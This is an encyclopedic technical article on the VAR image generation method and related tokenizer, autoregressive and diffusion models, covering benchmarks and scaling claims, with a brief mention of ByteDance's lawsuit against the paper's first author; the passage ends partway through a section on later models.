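# Visual Autoregressive Modeling (VAR): the image generation model and ByteDance's lawsuit against its first author

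## Image generation with tokens and with diffusion before VAR

Visual Autoregressive Modeling (VAR) is an image generation method, published in April 2024, in which a neural network first produces a coarse version of the whole picture and then progressively finer ones. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. By then ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that developed TikTok, had dismissed the paper's first author, an intern, and sued over alleged sabotage of colleagues' training runs.

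Five people wrote *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024): Keyu Tian, who listed both Peking University and ByteDance as affiliations; Yi Jiang, Zehuan Yuan and Bingyue Peng of ByteDance; and Liwei Wang of Peking University. They took an image generation method that borrows from language models, changed the order in which it works, and compared the result with diffusion, the dominant method at the time.

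### From pixels to tokens

A language model produces text as a sequence of discrete units, each dependent on those before it. To generate an image this way, a model must first have a way to divide it into units. It can use the pixels, an approach that Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Models in Vision*, trace back to a 2016 model called PixelRNN. But the sequences are very long. A colour image of 256×256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and a transformer, the network architecture behind modern language models, relates every element of its input to every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. According to Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, training on raw pixels also uses much of a model's capacity for fine local detail, leaving less for the large shapes by which people recognise objects.

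A tokenizer eases both problems. It is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and researchers train it separately, before they train the model that generates new images. The first network, the encoder, turns the image into a feature map f: a grid of h × w positions with a vector of numbers at each. The tokenizer also holds a codebook, a list of V learned vectors z₁, z₂, …, z_V. At each position (i, j) it finds the codebook vector nearest to the feature vector and records that vector's place in the list:

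q(i, j) = the v that minimises ‖z_v − f(i, j)‖

This whole number is the token. To turn the tokens back into an image, the tokenizer looks up each token's vector in the codebook, and the second network, the decoder, turns the grid of vectors into pixels. VAR's codebook has 4,096 entries.

Picking the nearest vector gives no useful gradient for training, so the gradient is usually copied from the decoder straight to the encoder, as if that step were not there. The training objective matters more for how the pictures look. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced a tokenizer called VQGAN. Besides penalising differences from the original image, its training uses a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that another network extracts from them, and a discriminator, a network that tries to tell rebuilt images from real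 ones. VQGAN rebuilt crisp textures where earlier tokenizers had blurred them. It describes a 256×256 image with a 16×16 grid of tokens, 256 in total.

Compression on this scale loses information, and details such as fur, thin lines and lettering are lost first. Esser and colleagues found that they could shrink each side of the image by a factor of 16, but beyond this the rebuilt images degraded badly, though landscapes tolerated more compression than faces did. A long codebook does not guarantee a rich description either. Only 973 of the 16,384 entries in their larger codebook were used.

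Tokens at more than one resolution also predate VAR. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals, 2019) encoded each image as a 32×32 grid of tokens for overall shape and a 64×64 grid for local texture. Its system generated the small grid first and then the large one, but it still produced the tokens within each grid one at a time, 5,120 in all.

### Next-token prediction and raster order

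Once an image is a grid of whole numbers, a model can generate it much as a language model generates a sentence. The grid first has to become a line. The usual choice is raster order: left to right along the top row, then the next row, and so on to the bottom right. If x₁, x₂, …, x_T are the tokens in that order, the probability of the whole image is a product of T factors:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

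A transformer learns these factors. For each position, it takes the earlier tokens as input and outputs a probability for every entry in the codebook. Training raises the probability of the actual next token. To make a new image, the program samples the first token from the model's probabilities, feeds it back in, samples the second, and continues to the end. Often it samples only from the k most likely entries, which excludes improbable tokens but somewhat reduces variety. This is called top-k sampling. A class label or text caption can start the sequence, so that every later token depends on it.

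Esser and colleagues applied this recipe to VQGAN's 256 tokens. Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to text with DALL-E. They placed up to 256 text tokens before 1,024 image tokens, which were drawn from a codebook of 8,192 entries, and trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer on 250 million captioned images. Google's Parti scaled the same approach to 20 billion parameters. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* that Parti's images improved consistently as the model grew.

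These systems were slow because they generated a grid of n × n tokens in n² consecutive steps. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives the example of a single image taking 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Tian and colleagues put the total computation on the order of n⁶, which assumes that the program recomputes everything at every step. Storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens, as language models routinely do, reduces the attention computation to the order of n⁴, but the n² steps must still run one after another.

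Tian and colleagues had other objections to raster order. Two tokens that touch vertically in a 16×16 grid lie 16 places apart in the sequence, so flattening obscures how close they are. A model that works only downwards cannot fill in the top of a picture from its bottom half. They also argue that the method violates its own mathematical premise, because the encoder mixes information across the whole image and every token therefore correlates with later tokens as well as earlier ones. This last objection is too strong, because the product above is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any set of variables in any order. Two-way correlations may still make the individual factors harder to learn.

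Esser and colleagues had tested whether another order would do better than raster order. They trained the same transformer, with the same starting weights and computing budget, on six orderings of VQGAN's tokens, including two spirals and a zigzag. Raster order gave the lowest prediction error on held-out images (4.767, measured as average negative log-likelihood). The highest error, 5.015, came from an order that visits a sparse sample of positions across the whole picture and then fills in the gaps. Of the six, this order is the closest to working from coarse to fine.

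This result is weak evidence against VAR because the experiment only changed the order of tokens in one fixed grid. The early tokens described scattered parts of the full-resolution image, and the model still generated tokens one at a time. VAR's early tokens describe the whole image at low resolution, and it generates all the tokens for each resolution at once.

### Diffusion and the Diffusion Transformer

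A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε, where ā_t sets how much of the image survives at noise level t, and a network learns to predict ε from x_t. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats, typically 250 times on the benchmark described below. Every step can change any part of the image, whereas a next-token model never revises a token it has generated. Most diffusion models also work on a compressed image (latent diffusion), but their autoencoder has no codebook, and the compressed image consists of continuous numbers.

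Until 2022, nearly every diffusion model used a U-Net, a network that relies mainly on convolutions, which combine values at neighbouring positions. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer and called the result DiT (Diffusion Transformer). An autoencoder first compresses a 256×256 image to a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position. DiT cuts this grid into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes all the vectors together. The noise level and class label adjust the scale and offset of the network's internal values. This technique, called adaptive layer normalisation, performed much better than adding the noise level and label to the input sequence.

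DiT did not change the diffusion process. Peebles and Xie showed that the U-Net was dispensable, and that image quality rose steadily as the transformer used more computation on each pass, whether through more layers, wider layers or smaller patches. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. DiT also allowed a closer comparison between token-based and diffusion models, because DALL-E, Parti and the model that Esser and colleagues trained on VQGAN's tokens were already transformers.

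### The ImageNet test

Researchers usually make that comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "flamingo" or "volcano", with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The model receives a class label and generates a 256×256 picture of that class. Because there are no captions, the test doesn't measure how well a model follows a written description. Researchers generate 50,000 pictures and compute two main scores, both using Inception, an image classifier that was itself trained on ImageNet.

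Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They ran real and generated images through the classifier, took the values in its last pooling layer, near the output, and summarised each set by its mean m and covariance matrix C. FID is the distance between the two summaries, treated as Gaussian distributions:

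FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise or black rectangles to real photographs, FID rose as the damage increased.

Peebles and Xie warn that small implementation details change FID scores. Even real photographs do not score zero. Esser and colleagues obtained 1.62 for ImageNet's validation images measured against its training images, and Tian and colleagues obtained 1.78. A difference of a tenth or two between papers therefore means little unless both used the same code. FID also fails to detect copying. Esser and colleagues deliberately overtrained a model on celebrity faces until it reproduced its training pictures, and its FID improved from 10.2 to 3.86.

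The inception score is older. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human judges. For each generated image x, the classifier gives a probability p(y | x) to every label y. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each single image and the labels vary widely across the whole set:

inception score = exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

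KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and p(y) is the average over all the generated images. A higher score is nominally better. However, the formula does not use real images, and many generators score higher than ImageNet's validation photographs, which score about 235. A score of 300 means that the generated pictures are easier for the classifier to label than real ones, but it does not show whether they are more lifelike.

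### Guidance and rejection sampling

Two techniques change these scores without any change to the size or design of the model. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the label during sampling. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without labels by randomly blanking out the label for some of the training images. At each sampling step the network makes two predictions, one with the label c and one without, and the program extrapolates from the second through the first:

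ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

With w = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger w makes the pictures more typical of their class and less varied. Next-token models can apply the same formula to the scores they assign to codebook entries.

The technique replaced an earlier one that steered the diffusion process with a separate classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol showed the trade-off with that earlier version in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Moderate guidance cut their model's FID from 10.94 to 4.59, but guidance ten times as strong raised it back to 9.11, even as the inception score kept rising. Ho and Salimans avoided using a classifier partly because they suspected that steering with one might inflate any score that is also computed with a classifier.

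The same suspicion applies to rejection sampling, which means generating extra images and discarding the weak ones. Razavi and colleagues proposed a version for ImageNet that keeps only the images a classifier rates most likely to belong to the intended class. When Esser and colleagues kept one image in 20, VQGAN's FID fell from 17.04 to 5.88. When they kept one in 200, the FID was slightly worse, at 6.59, but the inception score passed 400. Each image kept then takes as much computation as 20 or 200 ordinary ones, which neither score reflects. DALL-E similarly used a second model to rank 512 candidates for each caption.

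Tian and colleagues used both techniques for VAR, so a fair comparison has to check which of them each competitor used.

### Where the two families stood in early 2024

Next-token models clearly trailed diffusion models on ImageNet at 256×256. Even with rejection sampling, the best of them had a worse FID than DiT, though some had several times as many parameters. The tokenizer may also have contributed to the gap, along with prediction order. When Esser and colleagues encoded real photographs with VQGAN's tokenizer and decoded them without generating anything new, the reconstructions had an FID of 7.41 against the training images, much worse than DiT's FID for images generated from noise.

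The deficit did not extend to every test or every model that uses tokens. In 2022 Yu and colleagues reported a record FID for Parti on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Masked-prediction models such as MaskGIT, a separate family, fill in many tokens at once, at positions all over the grid, and need only a handful of passes. An earlier paper on a model of that kind had "language model beats diffusion" in its title, so Tian and colleagues claim to be first only among GPT-style models, which predict strictly in sequence.

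## How VAR generates an image from coarse to fine

VAR keeps the tokenizer and transformer of earlier token-based models but predicts a complete token map at each step. A token map is a two-dimensional grid of tokens that describes the whole image at one resolution. The first map is a single token, and the last is a 16×16 grid for a 256×256 image. Tian and colleagues call this next-scale prediction.

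### The multi-scale tokenizer

The transformer needs token maps of real images to learn from, and an ordinary tokenizer produces only one grid per image. Tian and colleagues kept VQGAN's encoder, decoder and training losses but replaced the step between encoder and decoder. VQGAN looks up the nearest codebook vector once for each position in the feature map f. VAR's tokenizer goes over the feature map K times, at increasing resolution. In round k it does the following:

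1. Shrink f to the size of map k.
2. At each position, find the nearest codebook vector and record its number. These numbers are the token map r_k.
3. Look up the vectors again and enlarge the grid they form to full size. Call the result z_k.
4. Pass z_k through a small convolution φ_k and subtract the output from f.

The next round works on what remains of f, so each map after the first corrects the maps before it. To rebuild the image, the program starts from a grid of zeros, adds φ_k(z_k) for each map, and passes the total to the decoder.

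A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the feature map be a 2×2 grid of single numbers, let the codebook hold −2, 0 and 2, and leave out the convolution:

f = [4, 2; 2, 0]

Shrinking f to one position gives its mean, 2, which is in the codebook, so the first map consists of the token for 2. Enlarged, it becomes [2, 2; 2, 2], and subtracting that from f leaves [2, 0; 0, −2]. The second round is already at full size and all four numbers are in the codebook, so the second map records them exactly. The two layers add up to the original:

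[2, 2; 2, 2] + [2, 0; 0, −2] = [4, 2; 2, 0]

A tokenizer that looked up each position only once in the same codebook would have had to record the 4 as a 2. Adding several entries together can produce values that no single entry has. With real images, some remainder is left after the last map, so the decoder works from an approximation.

The convolutions are meant to compensate for the information lost in enlarging a small grid, and they add only about 30,000 parameters in total. All the maps share one codebook, so a given token refers to the same vector at every resolution. Tian and colleagues report that recording corrections worked better than tokenizing separately shrunken copies of the feature map, but they give no figures.

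### Predicting one map at a time

The transformer learns the probability of each map given all the coarser ones:

p(r₁, r₂, …, r_K) = p(r₁) · p(r₂ | r₁) · … · p(r_K | r₁, …, r_{K−1})

Generation starts from a vector that represents the class label. After each step, the program adds up the maps generated so far, resizes the total to the dimensions of the next map, and gives the transformer one vector for each position. It adds learned vectors to these inputs to mark the position and the map. The transformer scores every codebook entry for each position, and the program samples an entry for every position at once. Classifier-free guidance adjusts these scores, and in the released code its strength rises in equal steps from zero at the first map to its full value at the last.

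A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every element of its input. Attention compares an element's query with the keys of the elements it can use and combines their values, giving more weight to closer matches. During training, VAR processes all the maps of a real image in a single pass, so it needs a mask to prevent coarse maps from using the finer maps they are supposed to help predict. The mask treats each map as a block, so a position in map k can use every position in maps 1 to k and none in later maps. Positions within one map can therefore exchange information, but that information comes only from coarser maps and does not include the tokens to be predicted at neighbouring positions.

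Generation needs no mask because the finer maps don't exist yet. The program keeps the keys and values of earlier maps in memory and reuses them, which is called caching.

The training loss gives every token equal weight, whichever map it belongs to. Kumbong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HMAR* that the finest map therefore counts 256 times as much as the coarsest, although the coarse maps set the overall structure. Their follow-up to VAR reweights the maps.

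The network itself is close to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with DiT's adaptive layer normalisation added. A single number, the depth d, fixes its shape. There are d layers, each with d attention heads and a width of w = 64d. Each layer has 4w² parameters for attention, 8w² for the feed-forward part and 6w² for the adaptive normalisation, so the main parameter count is

N = 18 · d · w² = 73,728 · d³

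Tian and colleagues name each model after its depth. VAR-d16 has about 302 million parameters and VAR-d30 has 2.0 billion.

### The cost of ten steps

For a 256×256 image, the released code uses ten maps, with sides of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16. *MVAR* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes. The squares of these numbers add up to 680, so VAR generates 680 tokens in 10 steps, while a raster-order model generates 256 tokens in 256 steps.

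Tian and colleagues argue that VAR also needs less computation, on the order of n⁴ operations for an n × n grid instead of the n⁶ needed in raster order. Their proof counts attention between all the tokens present at each step. In raster order, step i has i tokens, so the total is the sum of i² from 1 to n², which is about n⁶/3. For VAR, they assume that each map's sides are a fixed multiple a of the previous map's, which gives (a²ᵏ − 1)/(a² − 1) tokens after k maps. The squares of these totals add up to something on the order of n⁴, because the last term dominates the sum.

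The derivation is correct, but caching, which the proof leaves out, brings raster order down to the order of n⁴ as well: the program compares only each new token's query with the stored keys, which makes n²(n² + 1)/2 comparisons in all. For a 16×16 grid, the number of comparisons per attention head in each layer is as follows:

| | Raster order | VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 256 | 680 |
| Consecutive steps | 256 | 10 |
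| Query–key pairs without caching | 5,625,216 | 743,654 |
| Query–key pairs with caching | 32,896 | 286,434 |

Without caching, VAR needs about an eighth as much attention work as raster-order generation. With caching, it needs almost nine times as much as raster order and passes 2.7 times as many tokens through the rest of the network.

VAR is nonetheless much faster, because a graphics processor can handle hundreds of positions at once but cannot start a step until the previous one has finished. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares VAR-d16 with LlamaGen-L, a raster-order model of similar size. VAR-d16 used 215 billion operations per image and took 0.49 seconds, while LlamaGen-L used 93 billion and took 5.47 seconds. The operation counts are only a rough guide, because the paper's counts for larger VAR models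 rise in proportion to depth alone, when they should rise much faster because the layers also get wider. But the token counts also suggest that VAR needs more operations.

### Raster order and the independence assumption

The chain rule holds for tokens in any order, so raster order does not violate its own mathematical premise, contrary to what Tian and colleagues claim. As evidence, they plot the attention inside VQGAN's encoder for four ImageNet photographs and find that positions attend to others across the whole image. But VAR's tokens are also correlated in both directions. Its first token comes from an average of the whole feature map, so in the toy case the 4 in the corner helped determine that token.

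Some generation orders can be harder to learn than others. A raster-order model predicts the top-left token from the class alone, whereas VAR's last step predicts tokens from a rough version of the whole image.

The objection that flattening separates neighbouring tokens is also weaker than it sounds. VAR's transformer receives each map as a list of vectors, with added position vectors to mark where each belongs, much as a raster-order transformer does, although Tian and colleagues say that VAR involves no flattening. VAR's real advantage here is that no token in a map comes before another, so each position can use coarse information from every side.

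VAR gets this advantage by making an approximation that raster order does not need. It samples the tokens of a map independently, given the coarser maps:

p(r_k | r₁, …, r_{k−1}) ≈ product over all positions (i, j) of p(r_k(i, j) | r₁, …, r_{k−1})

*Logit Refiner* (Li, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a dataset that contains only the two possible 2×2 checkerboards. Both have the same grey coarse map, so the correct prediction for each square is a 50% chance of black and a 50% chance of white. If the model samples the four squares independently, all 16 combinations are equally likely and only two are checkerboards, so the result is wrong seven times out of eight. A larger network would not help, because the probabilities for each square are already correct.

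They also measured how much the approximation reduces image quality on ImageNet. They froze VAR-d16 and added a small transformer that takes its output and samples the tokens of each map one after another. FID fell from 3.30 to 2.81. Training the original model for the same number of extra epochs gave 3.12, and an add-on of identical size that still sampled the tokens independently gave 3.15. About 0.3 of the improvement therefore comes from joint sampling, which is small compared with VAR's lead over the older raster-order models. In most images, the coarser maps evidently determine much of what must be consistent between neighbouring tokens.

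The early maps are the most sensitive. Leaving the add-on out of the 3×3 map raised FID to 2.90, while leaving it out of the 16×16 map raised it only to 2.83. *LSRS* (2025) also reports that randomly replacing tokens in the second, third and fourth maps caused severe structural errors, because every later map builds on them. Kumbong and colleagues compromised between the two sampling methods. Their model fills in each map over several passes, a subset of tokens at a time, and users can change the number of passes without retraining. In VAR, the number of steps is fixed once training begins.

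### What the change of method contributed

Tian and colleagues tested the parts of VAR by adding them one at a time to a baseline, the MaskGIT paper's reimplementation of VQGAN's raster-order transformer. Inference time is relative to that baseline.

| Configuration | Parameters | Inference time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster-order baseline | 227 million | 1 | 18.65 |
| Next-scale prediction instead | 207 million | 0.013 | 5.22 |
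| + adaptive layer normalisation | 310 million | 0.016 | 4.95 |
| + top-k sampling | 310 million | 0.016 | 4.64 |
| + classifier-free guidance | 310 million | 0.022 | 3.60 |
| + normalised queries and keys | 310 million | 0.022 | 3.30 |
| Larger model (VAR-d30) | 2.0 billion | 0.052 | 1.73 |

Switching to next-scale prediction alone accounts for 13.43 of the 15.35 points gained before the model was enlarged, and the new model had slightly fewer parameters. This is the best evidence that the method works and that most of the improvement did not come from guidance or model size.

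This comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction order, however, because the new method also requires a new tokenizer. That tokenizer describes each picture with 680 tokens instead of 256, and its later maps can correct what earlier ones missed. Some of the drop from 18.65 to 5.22 may come from this richer description. Separating the two effects would require training a raster-order transformer on tokens that rebuild images equally well.

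The last row also combines two changes: a larger model and rejection sampling, which discards weak images. In their main results, Tian and colleagues report an FID of 1.92 for VAR-d30 without rejection sampling and 1.73 with it, so the larger model explains the drop from 3.30 to 1.92 and rejection sampling explains the rest. The relative inference time of 0.052 does not include the time spent generating the discarded images.

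A smaller discrepancy concerns the sampling settings. The preprint by Tian and colleagues lists top-k sampling from 600 entries and a guidance strength of 2.0, while the conference version lists 900 and 1.5 but reports identical scores. The instructions in the code repository, FoundationVision's *VAR* (2024), match the conference version. They describe 1.5 as a compromise between quality and variety, and suggest 5.0 for better-looking pictures.

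### Editing without retraining

Unlike a raster-order model, VAR can fill in any part of a picture from the rest, with no change to the network. The tokenizer first turns the existing picture into token maps. At every step, the program keeps the true tokens outside the missing area, and the transformer generates only those inside it. The totals passed to the next step contain both, so the generated content depends on the surroundings on all sides. The same procedure extends a picture beyond its edges. To replace an object, the user marks a box and supplies a class label, and the model generates tokens only within the box.

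VAR samples the tokens within each map independently, which limits how well the new part can fit. The true tokens in one map influence the hole only from the next map onwards, so in the final 16×16 map the new tokens cannot adapt to the finest details around them. Tian and colleagues tested VAR-d30 on these tasks and describe the results as decent. They show example pictures but give no scores or comparison with other editing methods.

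### Memory and links between distant maps

Caching saves computation but uses memory, because the keys and values of every map must stay in memory until the last map is finished. Zhang and colleagues found that, for batches of 32 images, the cache took up 5.7 of the 10.9 gigabytes used by VAR-d16 and 12.2 of the 23.1 used by VAR-d24. At 512×512 there are still ten maps, but they hold 2,240 tokens, so the cache for each image is 3.3 times as large.

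Much of what it stores appears to be redundant. Zhang and colleagues generated an image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads. Among the earlier maps, the most recent one received the most attention, and each position attended mainly to nearby positions in it. According to Kumbong and colleagues, this is because the input for each step is the running total of all the coarser maps, so it already contains their contributions.

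Zhang and colleagues' model, MVAR, therefore conditions each map only on the one before it, limits attention to a 7×7 neighbourhood, and needs no cache. After 80 epochs of fine-tuning, the MVAR version of VAR-d16 used 3.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 10.9. Its FID improved slightly, from 3.55 with the released VAR weights to 3.40. Recall, a measure of how much of the variety of real images a model covers, fell from 0.51 to 0.48.

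The gain in quality is harder to explain than the gain in memory. In shorter training runs, conditioning on all the earlier maps gave an FID of 4.84, on the last three 4.86, on the last two 5.01 and on the last one 4.35. FID improved only when the last map was used alone, but if distant maps were merely a distraction, removing them gradually should have improved it gradually. Other methods still keep some of the history. *AMS-KV* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retains the nearby maps and a small part of the cache for the coarsest ones, and *Markovian Scale Prediction* (2025) adds a compressed summary of earlier maps to the current one.

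Another way to make generation more efficient is to do less work on the fine maps, which hold most of the tokens. According to *Collaborative Decoding Makes Visual Auto-Regressive Modeling Efficient* (2024), these need far fewer parameters than the coarse maps, so a large model can generate the coarse maps and a small one the fine maps. *FastVAR* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead skips many of the tokens at high resolution, which made generation 2.7 times as fast and reduced performance by less than 1%. Work on the cache continued with *HACK++* (2026), which compresses it to a fixed budget for each attention head, and *VAR-Q* (2026), which stores its numbers at lower precision.

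## Benchmark results and scaling laws compared with diffusion

Tian and colleagues claimed that VAR generated better ImageNet pictures than the diffusion model DiT and kept improving with size after DiT had nearly stopped. In 2024, the claim about picture quality held for their largest models, by a small margin. The claim about scaling was based on a handful of diffusion models, and results from later ones contradict it.

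### VAR and DiT in 2024

The table gives the main results that Tian and colleagues reported at 256×256. L-DiT is an enlarged DiT from another group, Alpha-VLLM. Times are relative to VAR-d30.

| Model | Parameters | FID | Inception score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 675 million | 2.27 | 278.2 | 45 |
| L-DiT-3B | 3.0 billion | 2.10 | 304.4 | over 45 |
| L-DiT-7B | 7.0 billion | 2.28 | 316.2 | over 45 |
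| VAR-d20 | 600 million | 2.57 | 302.6 | 0.5 |
| VAR-d24 | 1.0 billion | 2.09 | 312.9 | 0.6 |
| VAR-d30 | 2.0 billion | 1.92 | 323.1 | 1 |
| VAR-d30 with rejection sampling | 2.0 billion | 1.73 | 350.2 | 1, without discarded images |
| Real validation images | – | 1.78 | 236.9 | – |

VAR's best score, 1.73, depends on rejection sampling, which the DiT and L-DiT results did not use. Without it, VAR-d30 scored 0.35 better than DiT-XL/2 but had three times as many parameters. DiT-XL/2 scored better than the similarly sized VAR-d20, at 2.27 against 2.57. VAR's speed advantage is much clearer. VAR-d20 was about 90 times as fast as DiT-XL/2, which needed 250 denoising steps. At 512×512, a VAR model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 2.63 against DiT-XL/2's 3.04 and was 81 times as fast.

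Tian and colleagues also call VAR more data-efficient because it trained for 350 epochs, compared with 1,400 for DiT-XL/2. But VAR processes 680 tokens per training image, while DiT-XL/2 processes 256 patches. Multiplying parameters, tokens or patches per image, and epochs suggests that VAR-d30 used about twice as much training computation as DiT-XL/2.

By 2024, it was hard to distinguish models at this level by FID. Real validation images score 1.78, and VAR with rejection sampling scored better than that, even though its images were less varied, with a recall of 0.60 against 0.67 for the real images.

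The code repository lists slightly different scores for the released weights, and independent measurements also differ a little. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, evaluated many models with the same code and measured 1.97 for VAR-d30 and 1.68 for the validation images. SiT-XL/2, which trains DiT's network with a modified diffusion process, scored 2.12. VAR's lead of 0.15 is small, given that generating exactly 50 images per class instead of drawing the class labels at random changes the score by about 0.1, according to *SWIFT* (2026).

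Yang and colleagues also propose a broader measure, FDr⁶. It computes the same distance with six image-recognition networks, divides each result by the distance for real validation images, and averages the ratios, so real images score 1. VAR-d30 scored 6.70 and SiT-XL/2, DiT's immediate successor, scored 8.44, so VAR's lead over SiT does not depend on FID alone. However, VAR-d30 is three times as large as SiT-XL/2.

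### What the scaling study measured

For the scaling study, Tian and colleagues trained 12 VAR models with 18 million to 2 billion parameters, all on ImageNet, and measured how well each predicted the tokens of the 50,000 validation images. The loss is low when a model gives the correct tokens a high probability. For the last and finest token map, they fitted these power laws to the loss L and to the share of wrong tokens E, where N is the number of parameters:

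L = (2.0 · N)^−0.23

E = (490 · N)^−0.016

On logarithmic axes the points lie almost on a straight line, with correlations near −0.998. Doubling the model's size cuts the test loss L by about 15% (a factor of 2^−0.23) but token errors by only about 1%. A hundredfold increase in size, roughly the whole range of the study, reduces errors by 7%. By this fit, the largest model's first choice is still wrong for more than half of the tokens. That error rate overstates the model's weakness, because several tokens may suit the same spot, and a model can greatly raise the correct token's probability without ranking it first.

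"Visual Autoregressive Modeling" includes a similar analysis for training computation C, based on the lowest loss that any model reached during training with a given amount of computation. For the last map, this loss is proportional to C^−0.13, so ten times the computation cuts it by about 26%. Larger models also needed less computation than smaller ones to reach a given loss.

The paper gives the training set as 870 billion tokens per epoch, a thousand times too many. Each of the 1.28 million images has 680 tokens, so an epoch has 870 million. Over 350 epochs, that comes to 305 billion, the maximum the paper reports for a whole training run.

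The fits are good evidence that VAR improves predictably on ImageNet up to 2 billion parameters. They have three limits:

- **Definition of the loss.** Tian and colleagues define L as the reducible loss, the part above a floor that no model could get below. The total loss therefore falls by less than 15% with each doubling.
- **Training length.** It varied from 200 to 350 epochs depending on model size, so the fit does not isolate the effect of size.
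- **Image quality.** The fit does not predict it. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters improved FID only from 2.09 to 1.92.

The scaling-law fit also cannot show that VAR scales better than diffusion. VAR's loss measures how well it predicts its own tokens, while a diffusion model's loss is the squared error in its estimate of the noise. These losses have no common scale, and even another token-based model would need the same tokenizer for its loss to be directly comparable with VAR's.

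### Whether diffusion transformers stop improving

The claim that DiT gains little or nothing beyond 675 million parameters is based on DiT-XL/2 and the two L-DiT models. Their FID scores, 2.27, 2.10 and 2.28, show no steady improvement, but they are already close to the score of real photographs. Their inception scores rose from 278 to 304 to 316.

Studies of larger diffusion transformers don't support a general limit at that size. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* surveys several of them. One found that a 7-billion-parameter model converged faster than smaller versions, and other groups have built models with 8 billion and 16.5 billion parameters. Architecture also affects scaling. U-ViT, another diffusion transformer, scaled more efficiently than DiT variants that take in text through cross-attention.

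*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) notes that formal scaling laws were rare for image models, and reports that a law borrowed from language models predicted video models poorly. Diffusion models were more sensitive than language models to batch size and learning rate, so the team set out to predict the best values of both for each model size and training budget. A large DiT that scores no better than a small one may therefore have been trained with an unsuitable batch size or learning rate.

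JiT, a later diffusion-type model that works directly on pixels, is a more direct counterexample. These are its published scores, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Refinement Networks for Visual Synthesis*, list them, beside VAR's:

| JiT parameters | JiT FID | VAR parameters | VAR FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 million | 3.66 | 310 million | 3.30 |
| 459 million | 2.36 | 600 million | 2.57 |
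| 953 million | 1.86 | 1.0 billion | 2.09 |
| 2 billion | 1.82 | 2.0 billion | 1.92 |

JiT improves at every step and beats the VAR model beside it from the second row down. Both families gain little from the last doubling.

### Strong results one token at a time

LlamaGen, published in June 2024, returned to generating one token at a time in raster order, using the architecture of Meta's Llama language models. Three of VAR's authors, Jiang, Peng and Yuan, also worked on it. LlamaGen scored 2.62 with 775 million parameters and 2.34 with 1.4 billion, and its best published score was 2.18. That best score is worse than VAR's but slightly better than DiT-XL/2's, so a model could beat DiT without next-scale prediction.

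*Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.48 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RAR, which predicts single tokens but randomises their order during training. That is much better than VAR-d30's FID, and the model is smaller.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between token-based and diffusion models to compression, which they measure by the number of bits that describe an image. With a codebook of V entries, each token carries log₂ V bits. LlamaGen uses 256 tokens of 14 bits, or 3,584 bits per image, and VAR uses 680 tokens of 12 bits, or 8,160. DiT's autoencoder stores 4,096 numbers, which take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. When Yu and colleagues enlarged their codebook from 10 to 64 bits per token, the FID of rebuilt photographs fell from 1.25 to 0.50.

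A codebook that large has too many entries for a transformer to score individually. Their model, BAR, still generates one token at a time, but a small additional network fills in each token's bits over a few passes. The larger version, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached an FID of 0.99. The smaller version scored 1.67 even with an ordinary prediction layer and 4,096 codebook entries, the same number as VAR.

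These results weaken the case that coarse-to-fine order itself produced VAR's quality. They also make it more likely that VAR's richer tokenizer explains part of its gain over the raster-order baseline. The comparison is imperfect because BAR's tokenizer starts from SigLIP 2, a network already trained on captioned images, and so benefits from data outside ImageNet.

### Better diffusion models and a blurred boundary

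VAR's lead over diffusion-type models was brief. MAR, published in the same month as LlamaGen, scored an FID of 1.55 with 943 million parameters. It is a hybrid that fills in an image in random order but uses a small diffusion network to produce continuous vectors, so it needs no codebook.

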